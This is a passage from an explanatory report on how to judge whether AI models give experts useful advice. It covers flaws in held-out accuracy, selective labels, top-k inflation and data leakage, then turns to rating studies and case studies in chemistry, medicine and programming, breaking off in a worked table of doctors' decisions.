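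Three of these models have the same top-1 accuracy, but GPT-5.5's top suggestion was unsound almost twice as often as MEGAN's. Among those three, higher top-5 accuracy went with more unsound suggestions. The study comes from XtalPi, whose own chemists checked the suggestions. XtalPi has an interest in finding a gap between accuracy and soundness because its product filters out unsound routes.

The recorded answer can also be wrong. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (Morgunov and Batista, 2025) describes a reference route with a chemically implausible step that combines seven ingredients. The top-scoring planning program reproduced that step exactly and got credit for solving the problem, while newer programs that avoided the step got none. The paper also reports correct routes that were counted as errors because they were shorter than the reference. Morgunov and Batista now accept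 any part of the recorded route that starts from chemicals that can be bought, but a wholly new route still gets no credit.

Chemists have looked for scores that don't depend on a single recorded answer. *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019) proposed round-trip accuracy, which uses another model to predict what the suggested ingredients would produce. A suggestion passes if the prediction matches the target molecule. The paper also reported coverage, the share of targets with at least one passing suggestion, and class diversity, which measures the variety of reaction types suggested.

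These scores depend on how good the checking model is. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, note that developers usually train this model only on reactions that worked, so it may not recognise ingredients that would fail to react. Current papers often report both kinds of score. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) reports both, and warns that round-trip figures from different studies can be impossible to compare when the studies handle invalid outputs differently. Zagribelnyy and colleagues instead score each suggestion from 0 to 5 by how closely it resembles reactions that chemists have reported. Those reported reactions come from US patents of 1976 to 2016, so a good reaction of a new kind could score zero.

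Blind tests with chemists can judge a model's suggestions without treating the recorded reaction as the correct answer. Maziarz, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models*, showed nine PhD-level chemists pairs of reactions for the same target without saying where either came from. The 599 comparisons covered several models and the recorded reactions. When the top suggestion from their model, RetroChimera, differed from the recorded reaction, the chemists preferred the suggestion about 64% of the time. Top-1 accuracy counts all such suggestions as errors, so the result suggests that exact-match scores can badly understate a model's quality. However, four of the nine chemists worked at Microsoft, which led the project, and no one ran the reactions in a laboratory.

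Imitation labels cause the same trouble wherever the label is a professional's choice, such as a caseworker's decision to open an investigation. A model that reproduced her decisions perfectly would score 100% and tell her nothing she didn't already think, although it might help a trainee. (Programmers use automated tests in place of a recorded answer, and the next section compares those with the judgement of the people who maintain the code.)

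### Outcomes known only for some cases

Developers can avoid imitating experts' decisions by labelling cases with what happened afterwards, such as whether a person on bail came back to court. But court records can't show whether someone kept in jail would have returned, so a test on those records covers only the people judges released. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper.

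Suppose a model gives each of 200 defendants a 20% risk of not returning to court. Judges release 100 of them and 20 fail to return, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The judges detained the other 100 for reasons that no one recorded, such as a threat to flee made in the courtroom, and 60 of them would have failed to return. If the judges trusted the model and released all 200, 80 would fail to return, a true risk of 40%. A test on the court's own records could not have predicted this.

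Missing outcomes are a particular problem for testing advice, because advice is useful only when it changes a decision. If a model recommends releasing someone whom the judge detained, the records don't show what he would have done if released. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can use lenient judges' cases to learn about people whom stricter judges would detain, but not about people whom every judge would detain. Medicine has the same problem, because biopsy results exist only for patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy.

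### What a list can add, and what it costs to read

Even with perfect labels, a high top-k score can overstate how useful a model's list is to an expert. Suppose experts write down their three most likely diagnoses for each of 100 cases, and the model also lists three.

| | On the model's list | Not on the model's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the experts' own lists | 84 | 1 | 85 |
| Not on the experts' own lists | 6 | 9 | 15 |
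| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model's top-3 accuracy is 90% and the experts' is 85%. But the experts already had the answer in 84 of the model's 90 successes, so the advice can add it in at most 6 cases. Experts who recognised every right answer on sight would go from 85 to 91, and with an uptake of 50% they would reach 88. (The model's ranking might also help them choose among diagnoses already on their own lists, which this count leaves out.)

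The totals alone don't determine this ceiling. If an expert gets 85 of 100 cases right and the model gets 90, the number that only the model gets right could be anywhere from 5 to 15. It would average 13.5 if their errors were independent.

Lengthening the list of predictions can raise the score without improving the model. A list of ten includes the first five, so top-10 accuracy can never be lower than top-5 accuracy. Maziarz, Liu and colleagues report both for RetroChimera on USPTO-50K.

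| Length of list (k) | Top-k accuracy | Gain over the row above | Extra suggestions per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | | |
| 3 | 80.7% | 24.0 points | 2 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 6.9 points | 2 |
| 10 | 93.2% | 5.6 points | 5 |
| 20 | 96.3% | 3.1 points | 10 |
| 50 | 97.9% | 1.6 points | 30 |

When the model gives 50 suggestions per molecule instead of 20, its lists include the recorded answer for 16 more molecules in every 1,000. A chemist who read every list to the end would have to check 30,000 more suggestions to find those 16 answers. If she recognized the right answer on sight and stopped there, she would check at most about 1,100 more, but a chemist who can do that needs the model less.

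The extra suggestions also tend to be worse. *RetroDiff* (2023) includes round-trip figures for an older model, GLN. When the list grows from one suggestion to five, the share of molecules with at least one valid suggestion rises from 82.5% to 94.0%, but the share of valid suggestions falls from 82.5% to 66.2%. The average list of five therefore has about 1.7 invalid suggestions, compared with fewer than 0.2 for a list of one.

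The cost of checking can decide whether professionals adopt a method that works. Wolczynski and colleagues give the example of double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same image. It improves accuracy, but doubts about its cost have kept it from spreading widely in the United States.

### Which cases went into the test

A held-out score can be too high because information about the answers leaked into the test. In medicine, this often happens when researchers split a dataset by image or recording instead of by patient. A model can then learn to recognise patients who appear in both the training and the test data, without learning anything about the disease (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*).

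Test data can leak the answer in ways that are hard to spot. Reaction databases often number the atoms of a product to show which atom of the ingredients each one came from, and assigning those numbers requires knowing the ingredients. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues report that the numbers affected the order in which a standard chemistry program wrote out the test molecules, and that this order made it easy for a model to guess which atoms had reacted. Some published results on USPTO-50K were wrong for this reason.

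Health records can contain another kind of leak. Doctors order tests and arrange extra visits when they suspect a disease, and Aziz and colleagues warn that a model may detect this activity instead of the disease. Such a model could score very well on held-out records but be nearly useless as an adviser, because it would only tell doctors what they already suspect.

Curated test cases can also make a model's warnings look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, and the developers test it on equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 90%, and 90% of the patients it flags are ill. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the same model is still 90% accurate, but of every 10,000 patients it flags 1,080, and only 90 of those (8%) are ill. A doctor there would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

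Patients also differ from place to place. Aziz and colleagues describe a model that detects chronic kidney disease from heart tracings, whose AUC fell from 0.885 on patients from the original setting to 0.861 at a community hospital. The AUC of a coronary artery disease model fell from 0.89 to 0.83. Neither drop would be a reason to abandon a tool, but some drops have been larger, as with the hospital sepsis model in the section on field studies.

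In retrosynthesis, scores fell much further. Zagribelnyy and colleagues compared the patent test set with 100 new molecules that don't appear in public reaction databases. RetroDFM-R, a specialised chemistry model, averaged 4.36 on the patent set and 1.53 on the new molecules, on a scale of 0 to 5 and counting only its best suggestion for each molecule. The patent reactions may have been in the models' training data, or the new molecules may be harder. The scoring method also relies on patent precedents, which probably favours the patent set.

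The order of the models hardly changed, though. Of the 11 models from other developers with results on both sets, only the top two swapped places, apart from a tie at zero at the bottom. As with ImageNet, this somewhat supports choosing models by held-out score, even when the score is far too high.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Developers can get more out of the same test cases by taking account of what the user would do with the output. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced together with decision curves in 2006, does this for treatment decisions:

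net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of ill patients whom a doctor following the model would treat, and FP is the number of healthy patients she would treat. The threshold t is the risk at which she thinks treatment becomes worthwhile. In the cost-loss model, t is C/L. With a threshold of 20%, t/(1 − t) is a quarter, so four unnecessary treatments offset one necessary treatment.

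The table applies the formula to an invented model and 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| Threshold | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit of following the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 450 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 70 | 120 | 0.040 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 0.010 | −0.800 |

Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. A net benefit of 0.040 is equivalent to treating 40 ill patients and no healthy ones in every 1,000 people. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody, so doctors with different views of the treatment can look up their own threshold. This model has a higher net benefit than either alternative at all three thresholds. The margin is small at 5% because treating everyone is already a reasonable policy at that threshold.

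But an expert would rarely treat everyone or nobody. Suppose the doctors, without the model, treat 80 of the 100 ill patients and 100 of the 900 healthy ones. At a threshold of 20% their net benefit is 0.055, so they would do worse by following the model, even though its decision curve looks good. The model could still give useful advice if it finds some of the 20 ill patients they miss. Net benefit can't show whether the model finds them, because it depends on totals and not on which patients the model and the doctors each get right.

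### Measuring what the expert doesn't already know

The simplest way to find out is to have experts answer the test cases without help, then calculate the model's accuracy on the cases they got wrong. In the example with the lists, the model found the answer in 6 of the 15 cases the experts missed, or 40%, although its overall accuracy was 90%. Developers can reuse the experts' answers for every later version of the model.

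They need many more than 100 cases. Six successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%. Experts also differ in what they miss, so a figure for specialists may be wrong for trainees.

Guo and colleagues give a more general method, which estimates the marginal value of a model from logged decisions. It needs records of past cases that contain the expert's decision, the model's output and the outcome. The steps are:

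1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the expert's decision alone.
2. Fit another that predicts the outcome from the expert's decision and the AI model's output together.
3. For each case, choose the best action according to each prediction, and score both actions against the actual outcome.
4. Average the difference between the two scores over all cases.

Suppose radiologists called 1,000 scans clear and 200 of those patients turned out to be ill. Given only the radiologists' verdict, the most accurate policy is to say "healthy" every time, which is right 800 times. Suppose the AI model then divides the same scans into 800 with a 10% rate of illness and 200 with a 60% rate. Saying "healthy" for the first group and "ill" for the second gives 720 + 120 = 840 right answers. The model's complementary information therefore adds 40 right answers on these 1,000 scans.

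Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from a Boston teaching hospital. They trained five image models to detect heart problems, using blood tests as the reference label, and compared them on 12,229 held-out images. They took the radiologists' decisions from written reports, which a program had classified as positive, negative or uncertain. Every model's output contained information that the reports lacked, equal to at least 20% of all the information value available from the reports and the five models combined. The reports also contained information that each model's output lacked.

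Guo and colleagues then tested whether the best model depended on the costs of errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, any set of costs is equivalent to a weighted mix of simple losses, each of which corresponds to acting when the probability of the outcome exceeds one threshold. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Under every loss, VisionTransformer was the most informative of the five models and Inception v3 was the least informative. Inception v3 also had a lower AUC (0.76) than DenseNet, ResNet and SwinTransformer (0.77 to 0.78).

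The same models therefore ranked best and worst in every decision problem considered, which is an example of Blackwell's condition being met in real data. A hospital could have chosen VisionTransformer without knowing how its doctors weigh a missed heart problem against a false alarm. Such a result was more likely here because all five models learned from the same images and labels, and the differences between them were small.

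The estimated amount of complementary information is less certain than the ranking. A radiologist knows much more about a patient than "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", and she wrote her report to describe an X-ray, not to predict a blood test. Some of the information the models appear to add may therefore be things she knew that those three categories left out. The estimate also varies with the statistical method, and Guo and colleagues got information values for this task ranging from 0.076 to 0.108 using three methods. Selective labels may also affect the estimate, since blood test results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

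The method estimates what a perfect user could gain, and real users may gain much less. Guo and colleagues compared their estimates with data on 1,088 people who made predictions in four tasks before and after seeing a model's advice. They conclude that complementary information predicts the improvement. It did for the two tasks with the most complementary information, but the task with the least, on cities, showed more than twice the improvement of the task with the second least, on census data. Four tasks are too few to settle the question. The section after next covers their controlled experiment along with the others.

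### What good and bad results establish

If the labels are sound and the test cases are new and similar to those users will see, a good held-out result shows that the model's output contains information about the answer. A person who is less accurate than the model could make better decisions by following it. If the developers also have experts' unaided answers, they can calculate the most the advice could add to those experts' accuracy. This evidence is enough to justify paying for a user study and to choose which version of the model to use in it.

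A model that does badly on a held-out test may still give useful advice. If the labels are imitation labels, the model may have made good suggestions that no one recorded. Even if the labels are true outcomes, a model with no value by itself may help when combined with the expert's own evidence, as in the earlier example of the rare disease. Guo and colleagues found no clear case of such a model in their data, so a buyer shouldn't count on this.

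When a model is tested against true outcomes, a bad result rules out automating the task or helping people who would simply copy the output. The strongest negative evidence comes from the cases that experts miss. If the model is wrong in nearly all of a large sample of those cases, it can correct almost none of the experts' errors, so its advice can't noticeably raise their accuracy and could at best save them some time.

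## What expert ratings and case studies add

A reference label leaves out much of what an expert would notice in a model's advice. For example, a suggested treatment may match the label but be too vague to act on. Developers can find such problems by showing the output to experts. In a rating study, experts score many outputs or choose between them, but don't have to act on any of them. In a case study, one or a few experts work through selected cases with the model while researchers watch and ask questions. Both usually cost much less than a trial, and developers often present them as evidence that a system is useful. But usefulness depends on how advice changes experts' decisions, and an expert can like a piece of advice without having used it to make a decision.

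### Who rates, and how

Results can depend on who the raters are. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest the next step in a hospital patient's care in *CLR-voyance*. On their own held-out test, which a language model graded, it scored 84.9% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%. Four physicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The two orthopaedic surgeons, who judged spine cases, preferred the new model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of pairs, but the two family physicians, who judged obesity cases, preferred it in 48.0%.

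The new model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's on the held-out test. The surgeons liked exhaustive answers, and one compared missing something to negligence. The family physicians wanted the answer first and thought exhaustive testing wasted resources. The two groups saw different cases, so these preferences may not explain the whole gap between their ratings, but an average of the two groups' ratings wouldn't describe either group. A hospital should get ratings from the kind of doctor who will use the system.

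Researchers don't always evaluate AI systems with people who have the relevant knowledge, or with any users at all. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) looked for studies in which people had evaluated systems that give reasons for their output. They read 274 healthcare papers that had seemed relevant from the title and abstract. They excluded 84 because no users had taken part, and another 18 because the participants lacked the knowledge the task required.

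Researchers also have to choose between asking for pairwise preferences and using a rubric. In a pairwise comparison, the rater only says which of two outputs is better. This is quick, and it works even if one doctor would give a 4 out of 5 where another would give a 3. However, a model can win every comparison and still be useless. A rubric has the rater check each output against a list of criteria, such as whether it adjusts a drug dose for poor kidney function. This can show what is wrong with an output, but the result depends on who wrote the criteria. Nagar and colleagues had a language model draft their criteria. The surgeons judged 83% of them relevant, and the family physicians accepted 94%.

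If two experts disagree about the same output, at least one of them is applying a standard the other doesn't share. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two doctors each approve 90% of a model's answers. If they approved answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so if they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Nagar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family physicians on whether a criterion was relevant. High agreement shows that raters share a standard, but not that advice meeting that standard leads to better decisions.

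Two more precautions help account for raters' prejudice and strictness. Blinding reduces the effect of prejudice by hiding where an output came from. A human baseline, which is a set of human answers that the same raters judge in the same way, helps show how strict the raters are. Without one, a low score could mean either that the model is bad or that the raters are strict.

### Code that passes its tests but not its review

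Programming is a good field for comparing expert ratings with automated scores, because software maintainers already review proposed changes as part of their work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it fixes the problem. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes.

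METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

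The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Their standards may have shifted, or acceptance may depend partly on who reviews the change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

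Some changes were rejected for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were rejected for more serious reasons, because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

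These differences may even affect which model looks best. METR estimated the length of task that each model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
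| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions, but one model ranks first by both. METR also warns that the estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. The table is therefore weak evidence about the order of the models, but much stronger evidence that the tests overstate what all five could do.

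The maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favoured the AI models. But they may have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects, which would raise the baseline and make the adjusted gap too large. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise her work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. It also says developers can still use benchmarks to compare models. The study covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and newer models may do better.

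Acceptance is also a harsh standard for judging advice to a programmer, because she can tidy up verbose code in a few minutes. METR partly tested this by counting every change that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, and the scores were still about half of those from the tests. But even a half-finished change may save her time.

### Code that fails its tests but helps anyway

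In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) showed 49 professional programmers twelve short programming problems each. Every problem came with a solution by one of five models and a correct solution written by a person. The programmers first judged whether the two solutions did the same thing, without knowing which one a model had written. They then learned which it was, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

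Of 213 solutions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) at least "somewhat useful". One such solution counted even and odd digits but failed on negative numbers, an error a programmer could fix with one small addition. Of 77 solutions that passed, they rated only two below "somewhat useful". Passing the tests therefore predicted that programmers would value the code much better than failing predicted that they wouldn't. Usefulness ratings correlated strongly with effort ratings (0.94) and slightly less strongly with ratings of perceived accuracy (0.87).

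Held-out accuracy can therefore understate usefulness as well as overstate it. But the 42% is probably too high for ordinary use, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately picked many problems where two automated scores disagreed: whether the code passed the tests and how similar it was to the human solution. This gave the sample extra cases of code that was wrong but nearly right. The programmers also had the correct solution on the screen, so they could see at once what was wrong with the model's code. Someone who needs advice has no correct solution and might spend an hour finding the mistake.

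METR's maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a change for only one of them. This is compatible with the older study's result, because code that is worth starting from is often not fit to use as it is, and the older study's short exercises were much easier to repair than a change to a large project. Which result matters more depends on what the programmer wants from the model. If she plans to edit everything, the effort of correction matters to her, and no test score measures that directly. Dibia and colleagues added a measure of similarity to the pass-or-fail score, which raised its correlation with rated usefulness from about 0.61 to 0.70. This is an easy improvement, but it makes the score a better predictor of ratings, which aren't the same as time saved.

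### When ratings and decisions come apart

An expert's rating would still be good evidence of usefulness if she tended to decide better with advice she rated highly. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings and decisions from the same doctors. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice on the diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the study told half of the doctors that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

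The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI system. The label affected their ratings about half as much as whether the advice was right. If a developer had asked them to rate advice they knew came from an AI system, their ratings would therefore have reflected their opinion of AI as well as the quality of the advice. The label had no clear effect on the other doctors' ratings.

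The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Whichever source it named, radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. So the radiologists followed the AI advice just as much, even though they rated it lower. They also rated wrong advice clearly lower than right advice, yet 28% of them gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other doctors.

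The experiment had only eight cases, and the doctors answered online with no patient at risk. It also had no group without advice, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not how the doctors would have done alone. But that doesn't affect its main lesson for rating studies, which is that the doctors' scores for the advice gave a different impression of it from the diagnoses they made with it.

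*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar split when it compared two ways of explaining a recommendation. The participants, who were members of the public, not experts, looked at a photograph of a meal and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of its nutrients. A simulated AI system gave them an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and an explanation. The explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the system had recognised.

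A proxy task, meaning an easier task that stands in for the real one, can mislead designers about which system people will prefer. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict a system's answer from its explanation, a proxy task researchers often use to check whether people understand a system. Most (62%) said they would prefer the system that showed similar meals over the one that listed ingredients. In another experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 63% of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the system that listed ingredients.

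Preferences in the real task were also a poor guide to performance. People trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, but didn't notice that the lists made them worse at catching the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, people who saw similar meals answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. When the system was right, the two groups did about equally well (78% and 81%), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

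If we take the figures at face value, similar meals lead to better decisions overall when the system is right less than about 83% of the time, and ingredient lists lead to better ones when it is right more often than that. The 83% is only illustrative, because the difference between 78% and 81% may well be chance. A preference score doesn't measure which of the two leads to better decisions.

Evidence that ratings mislead comes from programmers as well as members of the public. In the RealHumanEval experiment, which the next section covers, programmers' preferences didn't match how well they performed with different models.

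### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

The most direct check on a rating is to follow the advice and see what happens. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for research ideas, which are a kind of advice about what to study. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed them. The AI system's ideas, generated with the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got higher scores than the human experts' ideas.

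Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them a random idea on a topic of their choice. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out their idea and writing a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. A panel of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

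| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas were rated higher at first and slightly lower once the projects were finished, although the final difference could be due to chance when each idea is counted as one data point. A laboratory relying on the first ratings would have chosen the AI system as its source of ideas, but the finished projects don't support that choice.

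Within each group, the first scores were poor predictors of the second. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, but with 24 ideas a correlation that size could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate positive correlation, though it's unlikely that the first ratings predicted the second ones precisely.

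The reviewers' comments suggest why. Those who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one said that a good score depended entirely on the experimental results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Six AI ideas called for people to judge the results, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main result, so the switch to automatic scoring explains only a small part of the drop.

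The second scores are still ratings, and the ideas were all about ways of prompting language models. The study also provides little evidence about the ideas of today's models, which are much stronger than the one it used. It is more informative about the raters, who had most of the safeguards described above: they were experts in the field, worked blind and had a human baseline. Their scores still failed to show which source of ideas would lead to better projects, because the raters had to guess the most important thing, how well each idea would work in practice. A doctor who rates a treatment plan without treating the patient also has to guess how well it would work.

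### What a walkthrough can find

A case study offers more detail than a rating study, but without the numbers. *CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a typical example, describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of five heart and circulatory diseases from past diagnoses and treatments. The system also shows the doctor similar patients and lets her add or remove a treatment to see how the prediction changes.

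Jin and colleagues report both held-out scores and a case study. One of the scores is recall at k, the share of actual diagnoses that are among the model's top k. It was 69% for the top two and 90% for the top four, but there are only five diseases, so a list of four chosen at random would contain 80% of the diagnoses on average. The scores come from a random split of 64,269 stretches of medical history from 7,537 patients. If stretches from one patient fell on both sides of the split, the scores may be too high for the reason described in the previous section.

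For the case study, a heart specialist with over 20 years' experience spent about two hours with the system. He read one patient's record and found the predicted risk of heart failure plausible, since the patient had diabetes. He then edited the record. The predicted risk rose when he removed a drug that treats fluid build-up, and rose further when he delayed the patient's insulin. Jin and colleagues write that he verified the predictions were correct.

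"Verified" is too strong, because an edited record describes a patient who never existed. There was no outcome to check, so the doctor could only compare the predictions with what he already believed. He learns the least from predictions that pass this check. If the system had predicted something true that he didn't know, he might have called it a mistake.

The same sessions were much more useful for finding practical problems. Three other senior physicians each had a half-hour demonstration, tried CarePre and then answered questions. Two of them worked in China and pointed out that hospital records there were mostly free text and much poorer than the American data the system had learned from. One complained that there was no convenient way to type in a patient's notes. Another wanted the three main functions on separate pages, and two wanted a printed report that needed less clicking. A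 high recall score would not have revealed these problems, any of which could stop a doctor from using the system.

The physicians also thought of users the designers hadn't planned for, including insurance companies and patients. They expected the system to help inexperienced doctors most, particularly in rural areas. This fits the theory that advice helps people more when they know less, but the physicians were guessing about colleagues who hadn't tried the system. Such a guess is useful for deciding whom to recruit for the next study.

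A small study will usually find common problems but often miss rare ones. If a screen confuses half of all doctors, a study of four doctors has a 94% chance of including at least one who is confused by it. But if the model makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 50, a walkthrough of ten cases will miss it 82% of the time. Even ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26%. A few cases also can't show how large a benefit is, because if one doctor does well with the software, the reason could be the doctor, the cases or luck.

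### Why walkthroughs tend to flatter the model

The people who choose the cases can unintentionally make a system look good. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) presents SCEPTER, a system that reads a description of a patient, searches the medical literature and recommends what to do. The worked example is a 22-year-old student with anxiety and bad sleep who had gone from one cup of coffee a day to five. Bâra and Oprea explain that they chose this case because it allows three clearly different hypotheses, and SCEPTER organises its search around such hypotheses. The case is a sensible demonstration, but it provides little evidence of how SCEPTER would do with a patient who wasn't selected this way.

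The example also shows that advice can be relevant without being new. SCEPTER's first hypothesis was that caffeine was making the student's anxiety and sleep worse. In the notes the system started from, the clinician had already named high caffeine intake as a probable cause. A psychologist could reasonably rate that hypothesis fully relevant even though it repeated her own idea. The other two hypotheses, a therapy for insomnia and a possible attention disorder, may have added more.

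Bâra and Oprea also asked five psychologists at a university counselling centre to each rate recommendations for up to 150 cases on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the case | 4.5 |
| Can be turned into action | 4.5 |
| Trust in a clinical decision | 4.8 |
| Usefulness in routine work | 4.9 |
| Time saved compared with reading the literature | 5.0 |

No one timed the psychologists, so the 5.0 is a prediction. It also compares SCEPTER with reading the literature by hand, which a busy counsellor may not do for most patients. People can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time. In a trial covered in a later section, software developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

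The psychologists did give low marks to output they disliked. A version of the system that skipped most of the filtering scored 2.1 for usefulness, and a version without only the final selection step scored 4.3. This comparison is more informative than the full system's 4.9 alone, because it suggests that the filtering improved the output. But Bâra and Oprea don't report any blinding, so the psychologists may have known which version was the finished one. They also don't report how well the raters agreed or give a human baseline, so we don't know whether a colleague who spent an hour on research would have scored as well as the system.

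Experts also give higher ratings out of courtesy. An expert who has spent two hours with a system's developers may find it hard to tell them that she would never use it again. She may also rate how useful the system could be, rather than how useful it was in the session. The developers often write up the results themselves. They also often run the session and explain the difficult parts, which is help that ordinary users won't have. All the doctors in the CarePre evaluation agreed that the system took time to learn, and most doctors would not get a personal demonstration.

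Even asking people to talk while they work can change what they do. Buçinca and colleagues had another 11 people do the real meal task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanation with similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, although most of those who worked silently had preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. A doctor who talks a researcher through each screen may likewise examine the advice far more carefully than she would with a full waiting room. One of the physicians who tried CarePre was seeing more than 50 patients a day. (Ethnographers, who observe people using a system in their normal work, avoid some of this, and the section on field studies covers what they have found.)

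### How to make a small study more informative

Researchers can remove much of this bias without recruiting more experts. They should choose the cases in advance, ideally at random from recent patients, so that no one can drop the ones where the system does badly. Someone other than the developer should run the sessions. Some advice could come from a colleague but carry the same label as the system's advice, as in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, to provide a human baseline.

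The cases should also include enough of the model's mistakes. An accurate model may make none in ten random cases, and then the study can't show whether doctors would catch them. The mistakes should come from the held-out test, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most harm in X-rays where doctors tend to overlook the disease anyway, such as those with signs hidden behind the heart.

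The most valuable change is to record each expert's decision before and after she sees the advice. Suppose researchers pick 20 cases, ten in which the model is right and ten in which it is wrong, and five doctors each work through all 20. This gives 100 pairs of decisions.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Doctor right at first | 30 | 30 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 10 | 0 |
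| Switched from right to wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Doctor right at the end | 40 | 24 |

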